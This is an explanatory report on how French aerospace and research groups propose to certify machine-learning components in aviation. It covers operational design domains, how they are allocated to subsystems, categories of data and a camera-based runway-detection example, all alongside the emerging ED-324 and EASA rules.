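# Operational design domains and data-quality requirements in French machine-learning certification

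## What certification requires and who did the work in France

Before an aircraft system may fly, its maker must show an aviation authority that the system does its job safely. Machine-learning certification is the attempt to do this for systems in which some of the software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. French aerospace companies, carmakers and public research institutes have worked on the problem together since about 2020. They propose that engineers first write down the conditions in which the learned component must work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The engineers then turn the ODD into data-quality requirements, which are checkable criteria for the images or measurements used to build and test the component. The main worked example is a camera system that finds the runway during landing.

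The proposal is easiest to understand alongside aviation's existing method for trusting software, because it is meant to replace one missing part of that method.

### How conventional aircraft software gets approved

An authority certifies an aircraft, and the requirements for each piece of software are derived in steps from those for the aircraft. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps for large aeroplanes. Europe's certification specifications, CS-25, state the top-level safety objectives. The next level consists of industry standards that authorities accept as a means of meeting those objectives: ARP4754A for developing systems, ARP4761 for assessing their safety, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

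Engineers work out what would happen if an aircraft function failed and grade the consequence on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. The grade influences the architecture, including whether the function needs a backup. It also sets the development assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorous the development work must be, from E (least) to A (most). Loss of flight control on a large transport aircraft is graded catastrophic, so no single failure may cause it and its rate must stay below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

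Hardware engineers can estimate how often a part fails, because parts wear out and manufacturers collect the statistics. Software faults come from human mistakes rather than wear, and they produce the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur. The software standards therefore prescribe how carefully people must write and check code instead of setting a failure rate for it, on the principle that stricter rules leave fewer mistakes.

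The checking follows the links between requirements, code and tests. For example, a warning might have to sound if the aircraft descends below a certain height with its landing gear up. One person writes this down as a requirement, another refines it into detailed requirements (which sensor, what threshold, how long the condition must last), and a programmer writes code for each one. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, and then check which lines the tests ran. If no test ran a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for. An auditor can trace any line back through the requirements to the hazard that justifies it.

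### What a trained model changes

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that the French work mostly considers, engineers collect examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Each $x_i$ is an input, such as a photograph taken on approach, and each $y_i$ is its label, the right answer, such as the position of the runway in the picture. The model is a function $h_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$, often millions of them. A training algorithm changes the parameters until a measure of error $L$, the loss, is small on average over the $n$ examples:

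$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

A safety engineer cares about a different quantity, the average loss over the inputs that the system will meet in service:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(h_\theta(X), Y)]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of real operating conditions. Generalisation is the extent to which good performance on the examples carries over to new inputs. A low $\hat{R}$ is good evidence of a low $R$ only if the examples resemble inputs drawn from $P$, and nobody has an explicit description of $P$. An ODD is an attempt to describe $P$, or at least its limits.

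Engineers measure generalisation by splitting their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on a training set, choose between candidate models and settings on a validation set, and keep a test set unused until the final estimate. (In aviation, "validation" also means checking that requirements are the right ones.) The split guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a gap shared by all three sets. Delseny and colleagues recall the well-known classifier that relied on snow in the background to separate wolves from huskies. It would have scored well on a test set whose wolves also stood in snow.

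A trained model does not fit the chain from requirement to code, because no engineer chose the value of any given parameter and no parameter corresponds to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee drafting a machine-learning standard for aviation, contrasts source code that is traceable to functional requirements with a machine-developed low-level design that cannot be traced directly to a functional need. Reading the parameters does not help, and a test that exercises all of them proves very little, since nearly every input exercises nearly all of them.

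Machine learning breaks the link between a component's requirements and the learned parameters that make it meet them. The rest of the certification chain still holds, because the model is fixed once training stops, and programmers can implement it on an aircraft computer under the existing standards.

A second difficulty is that the software standards deal with systematic mistakes, while a trained model also makes statistical errors even when everyone has done their work properly. Delseny and colleagues compare the rate of these errors with the risk that the system can accept. If the model errs far more often than that, stricter development rules will not solve the problem, and designers must add an independent safeguard outside the model. If the two rates are similar, the model's errors and the engineers' mistakes both count towards the total. Existing standards suffice alone only if the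 model's errors are far rarer than the accepted risk. A vision model held to a limit of one loss in a billion hours will almost certainly need the safeguard.

### The DEEL white paper

Delseny and colleagues wrote as the certification workgroup of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning). IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute in Toulouse, runs this research programme with the Toulouse AI institute ANITI and two partners in Montréal. The contributors came from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, the car-parts maker Continental, the railway company SNCF, the defence procurement agency DGA, the aerospace laboratory ONERA, and the engineering firms Apsys and Scalian. They finished a first version in June 2020 and published the second in March 2021, after a review whose participants included Guillaume Soudain of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They covered only supervised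 models that finish learning before the system enters service.

The group first looked for components that authorities had already accepted despite some of the same awkward features. The closest was the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Like a trained model, it depends heavily on empirical data and returns a statistical estimate. Authorities accept it in positioning systems through DO-229, a standard written for that one function, which relies on precise statistical models of the surroundings (satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere). The group also considered commercial processors, which are so complex that certifiers treat them partly as black boxes. But certifiers trust processors because huge numbers of them have been in service for years and because their instruction set is strictly defined. Neither is true of a model trained for one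 task on one aircraft.

So no precedent transferred. I think the Kalman filter case is still instructive, because a good description of the environment the filter works in made it acceptable.

Mathematical proof was another option. Researchers had used the Reluplex method to prove properties of a 3-megabyte neural network that replaces 2 gigabytes of lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the network gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Reluplex handles properties that can be stated as linear combinations of the variables. Properties of distances and angles can be written this way, but nobody knows how to write "there is a runway in this picture" as a set of inequalities over pixels.

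The group calls this difficulty specifiability and illustrates it with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but the term is vaguer and engineers then have to define it too. All non-mathematical definitions have this problem to some degree. It is worst where machine learning is most useful, because the gap between the concept in the requirement and the data the computer receives is widest there.

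Delseny and colleagues concluded that if examples help define what a pedestrian or a runway is, then the dataset is part of the specification. Like any specification, it has to be correct, complete, consistent and accurate. It also has to be representative of the real environment, because otherwise the specification has gaps. Much of the later French work builds on this conclusion. An auditor can no longer ask which requirement a line of code serves, but can ask which operating conditions the data cover and who chose them.

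The fourth of the paper's seven main challenges covers three open questions about representativeness: how to prove that a dataset is representative of the ODD for a given use, how to quantify representativeness when the data are images or text, and which of the training, validation and test sets need to be representative.

The group took its idea of representativeness from statistics, where a sample represents a population if it has the key characteristics in similar proportions. The ODD defines the population. The group held that engineers must restrict the use of the model if they do not fully know the ODD. If they do not know how the population is distributed, they cannot demonstrate that any sample represents it. They can still sample at random, perhaps after dividing the domain into strata and sampling within each, or rely on an expert who approves the limits of the domain and judges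 whether the sample suits it. The group pointed to ecology for a way to decide how much data is enough, since field workers there keep collecting until the count of new species levels off.

Images make this harder because comparing two distributions requires a space with meaningful axes, which raw pixels do not provide. The paper describes a favourable case, a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms. They all show the same part of the body and come from a controlled procedure, so the variation comes mainly from known factors such as age and body size. The group thought a similar approach would be futile for object recognition in video unless engineers severely restricted the ODD. A runway approach seems to fall between these cases. The aircraft follows a roughly known path towards a known kind of object, but nobody controls the weather, the light or the surroundings.

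Members also disagreed about which datasets must be representative. Some wanted to require it only of the test set, because that set supports the claim of compliance. According to the paper, this proposal was very controversial, and there were two reasons against it. Developers would discover a weak training set late and at great cost, and the process would lose one layer of verification. The group tested no dataset and described its results as preliminary, so the paper is best read as a careful statement of the problem by people who would have to solve it. The group held that nobody can guarantee in advance that a sample of images from an open environment is representative, although engineers can detect some cases in which it is not.

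### Confiance.ai and its successors

Funding for work on these questions came mainly through Confiance.ai, a national programme that began in January 2021, two months before the white paper appeared. Its launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million for 2021 to 2024, of which the state's investment programme supplied €30 million. The thirteen founding partners were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research bodies (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX). IRT SystemX ran the programme, and the partners planned to commit more than 300 full-time equivalents at Paris-Saclay and Toulouse.

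The programme aimed to produce methods and software tools for putting AI into critical products, meaning those whose failure could seriously harm people or property. Data engineering was one of its five lines of research. Emmanuelle Escorihuela of Airbus and Juliette Mattioli of Thales both reviewed the DEEL white paper and later chaired the programme's steering committee.

Aviation was only part of the Confiance.ai programme. An October progress report, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), listed six initial use cases, none of which was runway detection. The closest to it was collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft; others included weld inspection and forecasting demand for liquid air. The report also announced that eleven laboratories had joined, along with other partners such as LNE, the national testing laboratory.

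By March 2024 the programme had nearly fifty partners and had published an end-to-end methodology, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). The first full trial was in car manufacturing. Renault had a working system for checking welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially on critical welds, and the partners applied the programme's tools for evaluating robustness, explanations and monitoring. This industrial test is a long way from an aircraft approval, and the account comes from the programme's own leader. CEA-List, a research institute within the CEA, dates the end of the programme to September 2024 and counts 120 published documents and more than 60 software components, about half of them developed within the programme.

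The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit, now looks after the results. According to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), it was created in Brussels in September 2025, after a year of preparation under Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. Airbus was not among them. The association inherited more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 tools, and by then the use cases behind them included autonomous landing.

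Research continues separately in CSIA (Trust in AI Systems), a 48-month project that IRT SystemX launched in June 2026 with partners including Thales, Safran, Naval Group and ONERA. According to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), the project will extend the methods to generative AI and to hybrids of neural networks with physical models or symbolic reasoning. It will also build tools for operational domains and ODDs, the central concept of the white paper published five years earlier, and add them to the open-source catalogue.

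### The rules in preparation

To get an aircraft approved, an applicant needs a text that the authority accepts, because research methods alone are not enough. In late 2026, the main texts for machine learning were still proposals and drafts.

The industry standard will carry two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because it is being written jointly by EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International, its American counterpart in this work. They set up the joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), laid out the committee's concerns about existing practice and what a new standard would need. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page names Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as chairs on the European side, and some members of the DEEL workgroup also took part. Because some of the same people worked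 on the French methods and the coming standard, the two are more likely to fit together. Companies that expect to apply for approval are also helping to write the terms, which is normal in aviation, where engineers, regulators and specialists have long drafted standards jointly.

Progress on ED-324 has been slow. SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee was already fine-tuning the text for a ballot in February 2024, with support from EASA and the American and Brazilian authorities. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The exact day probably means little, because EUROCAE also gives 31 December as the publication date of the committee's two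 finished reports, which came out in April 2021 and on 12 December 2024. A companion report with worked use cases has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and will exclude the two strictest assurance levels.

EASA has also been working on the problem, under the heading of learning assurance, which means planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Its reasons match the French diagnosis. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, observes that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

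EASA has published a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Proposed Issue 3, published on 3 June 2026, adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The agency took comments on the proposal until 12 August and described it as the last one foreseen under its current roadmap (EASA, 2026).

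The binding rules will come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency drafted it in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must be incorporated into aviation law. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses as of September, and a second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

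## Defining the operating domain and dividing it among system levels

An operating domain starts as a list of conditions and the values each may take. Aircraft makers have long written such lists for whole aeroplanes, because operational requirements specify how high, how fast and in what weather an aircraft must fly. With machine learning, engineers must also derive a list for the learned component from the aircraft's list, in enough detail to guide data collection.

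*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes a way to define the operating domain and divide it among system levels. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, from Thales, Airbus and two American organisations, shaped the paper's terms in discussions with the ED-324 committee and meant them for the committee's standard.

### From the aircraft to the model

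The procedure begins with the whole system's operational domain (OD), which Kaakai and colleagues define as a specification of all foreseeable operating conditions in which the end product must fulfil its missions. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA expects an applicant to write the OD as part of a concept of operations, which describes how the system will work from the users' point of view, including when it does not perform as expected.

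Engineers describe the domain through parameters, each with a range of admissible values and, where relevant, a distribution of how often those values occur over a given period. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the system, including air temperature and pressure, wind, rain, ice, dust and, for an optical sensor, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe the system itself, such as its altitude, its Mach number (airspeed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and its pitch, roll and yaw. System-health parameters define whether the component has to work only when everything else does, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. If engineers leave out the health group, they could train a model only on readings from healthy sensors, giving it no examples of a faulty one.

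For $k$ numerical parameters, the ranges mark out a box, and the domain $D$ is often only part of it:

$$D \subseteq [a_1,b_1]\times[a_2,b_2]\times\cdots\times[a_k,b_k]$$

Even when each parameter is within its range, some combinations of values never occur or are too dangerous to allow. EASA therefore also wants applicants to consider dependencies between parameters, so that the range of one can change with the value of another.

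Engineers then allocate the OD as they allocate requirements. They decide which part of it each subsystem must handle and refine that part with the detail the lower level needs. The result is the operational design domain (ODD) of that level. The lowest functional unit that system engineers deal with is the ML constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the processing before and after them, such as code that normalises the inputs or blends the outputs of several models. Its share of the domain is the constituent ODD. Each trained model inside the constituent has its own model ODD, which may be identical to the constituent ODD but is often smaller.

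EASA formalised the OD because aviation's existing records of operating conditions are less formal than machine learning requires. It added the constituent ODD because a system-level description is too coarse for selecting training data. EASA's objective DA-03 requires the applicant to define the constituent's parameters and trace them to their counterparts in the OD, if they have any. The OD of a landing aid might include rain, for example, but is unlikely to include the camera's contrast characteristics or the blur caused by vibration, so engineers have to add these when they write the constituent ODD.

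Engineers can also change the ranges at lower system levels. They may narrow them, for instance by limiting the learned component to milder weather than the rest of the system. In exceptional cases they widen a range beyond the OD, because training on extra conditions can improve the model's performance within the OD.

EASA also suggests that engineers could stop refining the ODD once the model or constituent meets certain performance requirements. This is practical, but it tempts engineers to narrow the domain until the model passes. Narrowing it does no harm if the system engineers know about it and something else covers the excluded conditions. To guard against gaps that are unknown to the system engineers or left uncovered, EASA requires applicants to feed any requirement that arises during the learning work back to the system level and the safety assessment.

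### One term, two levels

The term ODD comes from the car industry, and EASA adapted its own definition from J3016, SAE's standard on levels of driving automation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the road definition, which covers the conditions in which an automated driving system or one of its features should function, such as places, times of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (2024) uses the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which needs visible lane markings and asks the driver to take over in heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog or at construction sites. A buyer can understand these conditions without knowing which parts of the car contain machine learning.

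EASA kept much of the road definition's wording but applied it to the ML constituent instead of the driving system, and called the whole system's conditions the OD. A carmaker's ODD therefore corresponds roughly to an aircraft maker's OD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the two fields use "ODD" for different concepts. They had to clarify the terms before they could borrow methods from road vehicles.

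Road engineers usually build an ODD around driving scenarios, as the French transport ministry did in DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022). Kaakai and colleagues start from data instead, because engineers will use the constituent ODD to decide which examples to gather. A driver or pilot can act on "no heavy fog", but a vision model receives only pixel values, so its ODD has to describe the images themselves. Engineers need a separate method to translate conditions such as fog into these image descriptions.

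### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the allocation with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft may fly. The envelope for all phases of flight serves as the OD. They allocate the take-off part of it to a subsystem that contains machine learning, and refine it for the ML constituent:

$$0 \le \text{Mach} \le 0.4, \qquad -1300\ \text{ft} \le \text{altitude} \le 15\,000\ \text{ft}$$

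The negative altitudes allow for airfields below sea level. In the example, engineers have too little take-off data from these airfields to train a model, so they start the model ODD at 0 ft and leave the Mach range unchanged. The constituent must still handle an aircraft taking off at −500 ft, but without the model, for instance by switching to an alternative function.

The two ranges describe a rectangle, but Kaakai and colleagues draw the constituent ODD with five sides. They point out that an aircraft cannot be at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft during take-off, because no runway is that high. Cutting off that corner gives the rectangle a fifth side, so the range of one parameter probably depends slightly on the value of the other.

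They then consider heavy cargo aircraft, which can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude such aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation. In the second case, the limit should have been Mach 0.5. The as-specified constituent ODD is then smaller than the as-operated one, because it excludes take-offs at speeds such as Mach 0.45 that occur in operation.

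The error in this case occurs before any machine learning. A dataset could cover every part of the as-specified ODD and still contain no heavy cargo aircraft at full take-off speed. Every check of the data against the ODD would pass, because both have the same gap.

### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues use the same envelope to define six categories of data. The points below come from their example, and each point's category applies to the model ODD (Mach 0 to 0.4, 0 to 15,000 ft).

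| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Parameters at their extremes together, at a vertex of the domain | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Data inside the domain only because of a data-handling error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, where the true altitude was 20,000 ft |
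| Novelty | Data that satisfy every stated parameter but should have been excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft |

A data point's category depends on whether it is judged against the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose domain extends below sea level. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model and a corner case for the constituent. Two engineers discussing outliers may therefore mean different data, which require different responses in operation.

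Corner cases can also be feasible or infeasible. A feasible corner case belongs to the intended function and lies at a vertex of the ODD. An infeasible one, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, lies outside the ODD and counts as an outlier.

Kaakai and colleagues describe corner cases in two incompatible ways. Their definition requires at least one parameter at an extreme value, but a later passage on infeasible corner cases refers to two or more at the same time. The first wording would make every edge case a corner case, yet they also state that the categories do not overlap within a given allocation. The table above follows the second wording, which fits their plotted points.

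EASA's reference list includes a 2022 Thales document on the ODD, and its definition of novelty is almost the same as that of Kaakai and colleagues, but it defines edge and corner cases differently again. For EASA, an edge case is a situation that occurs rarely with respect to one parameter, and a corner case is one that occurs rarely with respect to at least two. An extreme value is not necessarily rare. Every take-off begins at Mach 0, which is an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues because it is the lower limit of the range. A value in the middle of a range can also be rare. An applicant who promises to test the edge cases should say which definition applies, because the two lead to different test sets.

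Inliers and novelties are difficult categories because both look like good data. The inlier in the table comes from a scaling error that turned 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft. A model that receives such a point can produce a control value suited to high altitude while the aircraft is still low.

The novelty comes from a missing parameter, air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the list of parameters omits temperature, the model can receive a Mach number that looks ordinary but means something different from what it meant in the training data. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the response at Mach 0.3 is the one that would suit Mach 0.225. Temperature alone could not plausibly cause a gap that large. The speed of sound varies with the square root of absolute temperature, so the absolute temperature would have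 to be $(0.3/0.225)^2 \approx 1.8$ times as high. But the mechanism is real, and it could affect any model whose inputs change meaning with an unrecorded condition.

### Choosing which conditions to list

Real systems need many more parameters than the two that make a clear diagram, and the six categories do not help in choosing them. Kaakai and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that aviation standards and guidance contained no rigorous process for developing and validating a constituent ODD.

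*Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems* (2024), a Confiance.ai publication, argues that the ODD concept was developed for cars and lacks the systems-engineering guidance that other industries need to define one. It proposes a definition for any industry and uses risk analysis to determine the domain, taking into account regulation and users' expectations as well as technology and the environment. Its worked example is maritime, which at least shows that the approach can be applied beyond roads.

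Werner and colleagues adapted this method into a three-stage process for aviation. During initialisation, engineers draw up a set of attributes from the concept of operations and assign values to them. During refinement, they compare the result with operating scenarios, industry standards and expert opinion, and add any new conditions they find to the scenarios. Finally, they verify and validate the domain, checking that it includes all the conditions needed to meet the requirements and agrees with the concept of operations.

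A risk-based method is attractive because it gives engineers a reason to leave conditions out of a list that otherwise has no natural end. Its weakness is that somebody must already suspect that a condition matters, which is hard to know with a trained model. Werner and colleagues concede that developers cannot tell which patterns in the data will be most useful to a deep network. One classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and an analyst looking for hazards would have had little reason to list snow.

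The other option is a ready-made list. The French project PRISSMA, which ran from 2021 to 2024, produced one for automated passenger shuttles and delivery vehicles. *Operational Design Domain* (Hedhli and Jouve, 2022) arranges it as a tree with three levels. The top level has six themes: physical infrastructure, scenery, environmental conditions, traffic conditions, digital infrastructure and operational constraints. The themes divide into 28 headings, and the headings into attributes, each with a scale or a set of possible values. For instance, the roadway type heading, under physical infrastructure, includes the attribute road category, whose possible values are one-way, two-way, divided and variable lane assignment.

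Hedhli and Jouve marked whether each attribute can help describe one or more of three things. These are the ODD, meaning the conditions that the vehicle can accept; the OD, which in PRISSMA means the real conditions that the vehicle meets on its route; and the scenarios that testers should imagine. The compass direction of a road belongs only to the OD and the scenarios, because direction itself does not affect a vehicle's ability to drive. A low sun shining straight at the vehicle may affect that ability, and Hedhli and Jouve note that this may be linked to the road's direction.

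PRISSMA's "OD" is easy to confuse with aviation's. Kaakai and colleagues use the term for a specification, which can be wrong about the world, as the cargo aircraft show, while Hedhli and Jouve use it for the world itself. Hedhli and Jouve's approach lets an operator compare a route with a vehicle's capabilities attribute by attribute, in the same vocabulary. They hold that someone must prove this comparison, and they require a fallback whenever the vehicle leaves its ODD.

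A common list also helps manufacturers, operators and regulators use words the same way. But much of this one covers lanes, junctions and road users, and only some branches, such as weather and illumination, would apply to an aircraft on approach. Werner and colleagues think a single list for all of aviation is infeasible because the uses are too varied. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues more broadly that ODDs are complex enough to need more general concepts than trees. For example, whether low sun dazzles a camera depends on road direction, time and cloud together, and these are on different branches or on none.

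### DLR's table

EASA states the objectives but does not prescribe a format for recording the parameters engineers have chosen. Stefani (2026) observes that an ODD is often just a list, and that there is a gap between having such a list and demonstrating in practice that the ODD has been covered.

Werner and colleagues propose a table adapted from the 2023 road-vehicle standard ISO 34503. Each row gives one attribute with its value and unit, under the heading of scenery, environment or dynamic elements (the aircraft itself and others nearby). A qualifier marks each condition as included or excluded. Operators must not use the system in an excluded condition, or must switch the system off. Anything absent from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and engineers must validate that assumption. For the constituent ODD, Werner and colleagues add a fourth heading for influences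 from other parts of the system, and two columns for the distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them.

They tried the format on PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large lookup tables. Its OD has 37 rows, covering everything from the type of airspace to the rate at which the aircraft must be able to turn. For the network that gives vertical advice, they went through the attributes and asked which were relevant to its task. Absolute altitude was not, because the network needs only the difference in height between two aircraft. Each may climb or descend at up to 5,000 ft per minute, and the network considers conflicts up to 60 seconds ahead, so the largest difference that matters is

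$$\Delta h_{\max} = 2 \times 5000\ \text{ft/min} \times 1\ \text{min} = 10\,000\ \text{ft}$$

The constituent ODD therefore runs from −10,000 to 10,000 ft of relative altitude. This range can be traced back to the vertical speeds in the OD, the kind of traceability EASA asks for in objective DA-03.

Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for horizontal advice with an earlier one for the same task from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. The MLEAP version consists of six ranges, while Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes in theirs (the table has 18 rows), including the aircraft's ability to turn and the restriction to aeroplanes. Without that restriction, a dataset full of helicopters could satisfy the ODD.

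The comparison also shows why a column for units is useful. The MLEAP ranges are given without units, and Werner and colleagues describe the speeds as feet per minute. The upper limit of 1,200 would then be about 12 knots, far too slow for an aeroplane, so the intended unit is presumably feet per second. Confusion over units is one way inliers get into a dataset.

The format falls short of EASA's definition in two respects, both of which Werner and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot express conditional ranges, where the limits on one parameter depend on the value of another, so the five-sided take-off domain would become a rectangle that includes the impossible corner. It also cannot express how conditions change over time.

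The other shortfall is in the distribution column, which EASA's definition makes essential. In the table for vertical advice, 7 of the 16 rows have an entry, and all 7 entries are "constant". Werner and colleagues leave the rest open until engineers have collected the data, and rate this EASA objective as only partly met. But engineers need to specify the distribution in advance so that they can check the dataset against it, because a distribution copied from the dataset would always match.

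Two of the constants also look doubtful. The tables set both GPS error and the pilot's reaction time to zero, the latter in line with earlier research on such systems. Taken literally, this ODD excludes every human pilot, since none can react instantly. The format does make the assumption easy to spot, whereas a six-range ODD would have left out reaction time entirely.

### How a missing parameter comes to light

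Werner and colleagues included reaction time in the tables because they had drawn a diagram of an encounter between two aircraft. They listed each aircraft's position, velocity and navigation equipment, then added the pilot, which led them to include the pilot's delay. They had also examined the dataset behind an earlier version of the vertical network, but it added no parameters because it recorded only the advice and four attributes they had already identified.

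They also recommend that, before anyone trains a model, engineers follow a signal from its source to the sensor and list everything it meets on the way, or look through standards, sensor specifications and datasets from similar projects. EASA anticipates that experts in both the wider system and the constituent will validate the result by reviewing whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete.

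No existing test can prove that engineers have defined an operating domain correctly. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* describes a complete definition of the operating context as possibly intractable in complex, open surroundings. It also finds that existing descriptions vary in their level of detail and often use the wrong level. The take-off example is easier because physics limits the relevant conditions, but even there engineers could reasonably forget temperature.

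According to Kaakai and colleagues, engineers usually discover errors in the operational design domain (ODD) during testing, ODD validation, or analysis of in-service data. A wrong limit is much easier to find than a missing parameter. If a cargo aircraft takes off at Mach 0.45 and exceeds a written limit, a simple check can flag it and an engineer can ask whether the limit was right. If temperature is not a listed parameter, no limit check will flag a hot day. Kaakai and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to detect a novelty in operation, because if engineers knew how to detect it, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. At best, engineers may notice its effects, such as the model's output leaving the permitted range.

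In testing, a flaw in the domain's definition is more likely to appear as a group of errors well inside the domain that no listed parameter explains. Engineers then have to work out what the errors have in common and add a parameter or change a range. Either change means more work on the data. If they add temperature to the take-off domain, for example, they have to show that their examples cover hot and cold days as well as the permitted speeds and altitudes. They can do this with the existing data only if someone recorded the temperature at the time.

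## Turning operating conditions into properties of images

Engineers can limit an altitude input to between 0 and 15,000 ft and check every reading against those limits. They can't check camera images in the same way, because what an image shows depends on how its pixels are arranged. An original synthetic image in LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of mostly synthetic runway pictures, has about 6.5 million pixels. Almost any of them can take almost any colour in a valid picture of a runway, and a picture of a car park can use the same colours. This is the specifiability problem that the DEEL white paper raised.

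Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* when defining the domain of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The researchers, from SNCF, Airbus, DGA, IRT Saint Exupéry and ONERA, first described the detector's ODD as the infinite set of all images that a camera could capture while landing on an extremely large set of runways. They called this description unexploitable. Although accurate, it doesn't help engineers decide whether a particular image belongs or which images to collect next. The team therefore started from the geometry of a landing, which has ranges, and worked from there to the images.

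### The landing cone and its restrictions

The system has a camera in the aircraft's nose and works in three stages. A trained detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a conventional calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation. Cappi and colleagues studied only the detector, but its domain has to be derived from the whole system's operating conditions. They call those conditions the system-level ODD, which corresponds to EASA's OD, and define them with six parameters.

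| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance along the ground to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (NM) |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the line between the aircraft and the aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Angle away from the runway's centreline, measured at the aiming point | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
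| Pitch | Nose up or down relative to the horizontal | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Bank to the left or right | −10° to 10° |

The aiming point is 300 m beyond the threshold, the line that marks the start of the runway. At 3 NM (5,556 m), the aircraft may be up to 389 m to either side of the centreline and between 213 and 369 m above the aiming point. These limits shrink in proportion to the distance, so the region is called the generic landing approach cone. The distance to its outer end is close to the three miles of visibility required for visual flight in the United States. Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025) cite this rule in their conference presentation, *LARD 2.0*, as part of the motivation for the project.

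The pitch range of −8° to 0° looks odd because the team defines pitch as the angle of the aircraft, and airliners usually fly the approach with the nose a few degrees up. The range makes more sense as the angle of a camera tilted towards the runway.

Cappi and colleagues then added four restrictions:

1. The runway has a "piano", the pattern of stripes just after the threshold.
2. The aircraft is inside the cone of only one runway, although others may be visible.
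3. The whole runway is visible in the image.
4. The landing takes place in clear daylight, without clouds, rain or other adverse weather.

The first three came from the task. An object detector returns a box for every runway it finds and cannot determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so the team limited the problem to one runway. Full visibility suits the dataset's labels, which give the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing the dataset first released in 2023, notes that this representation becomes unstable when something hides part of the runway, and that restricting the task avoids the problem.

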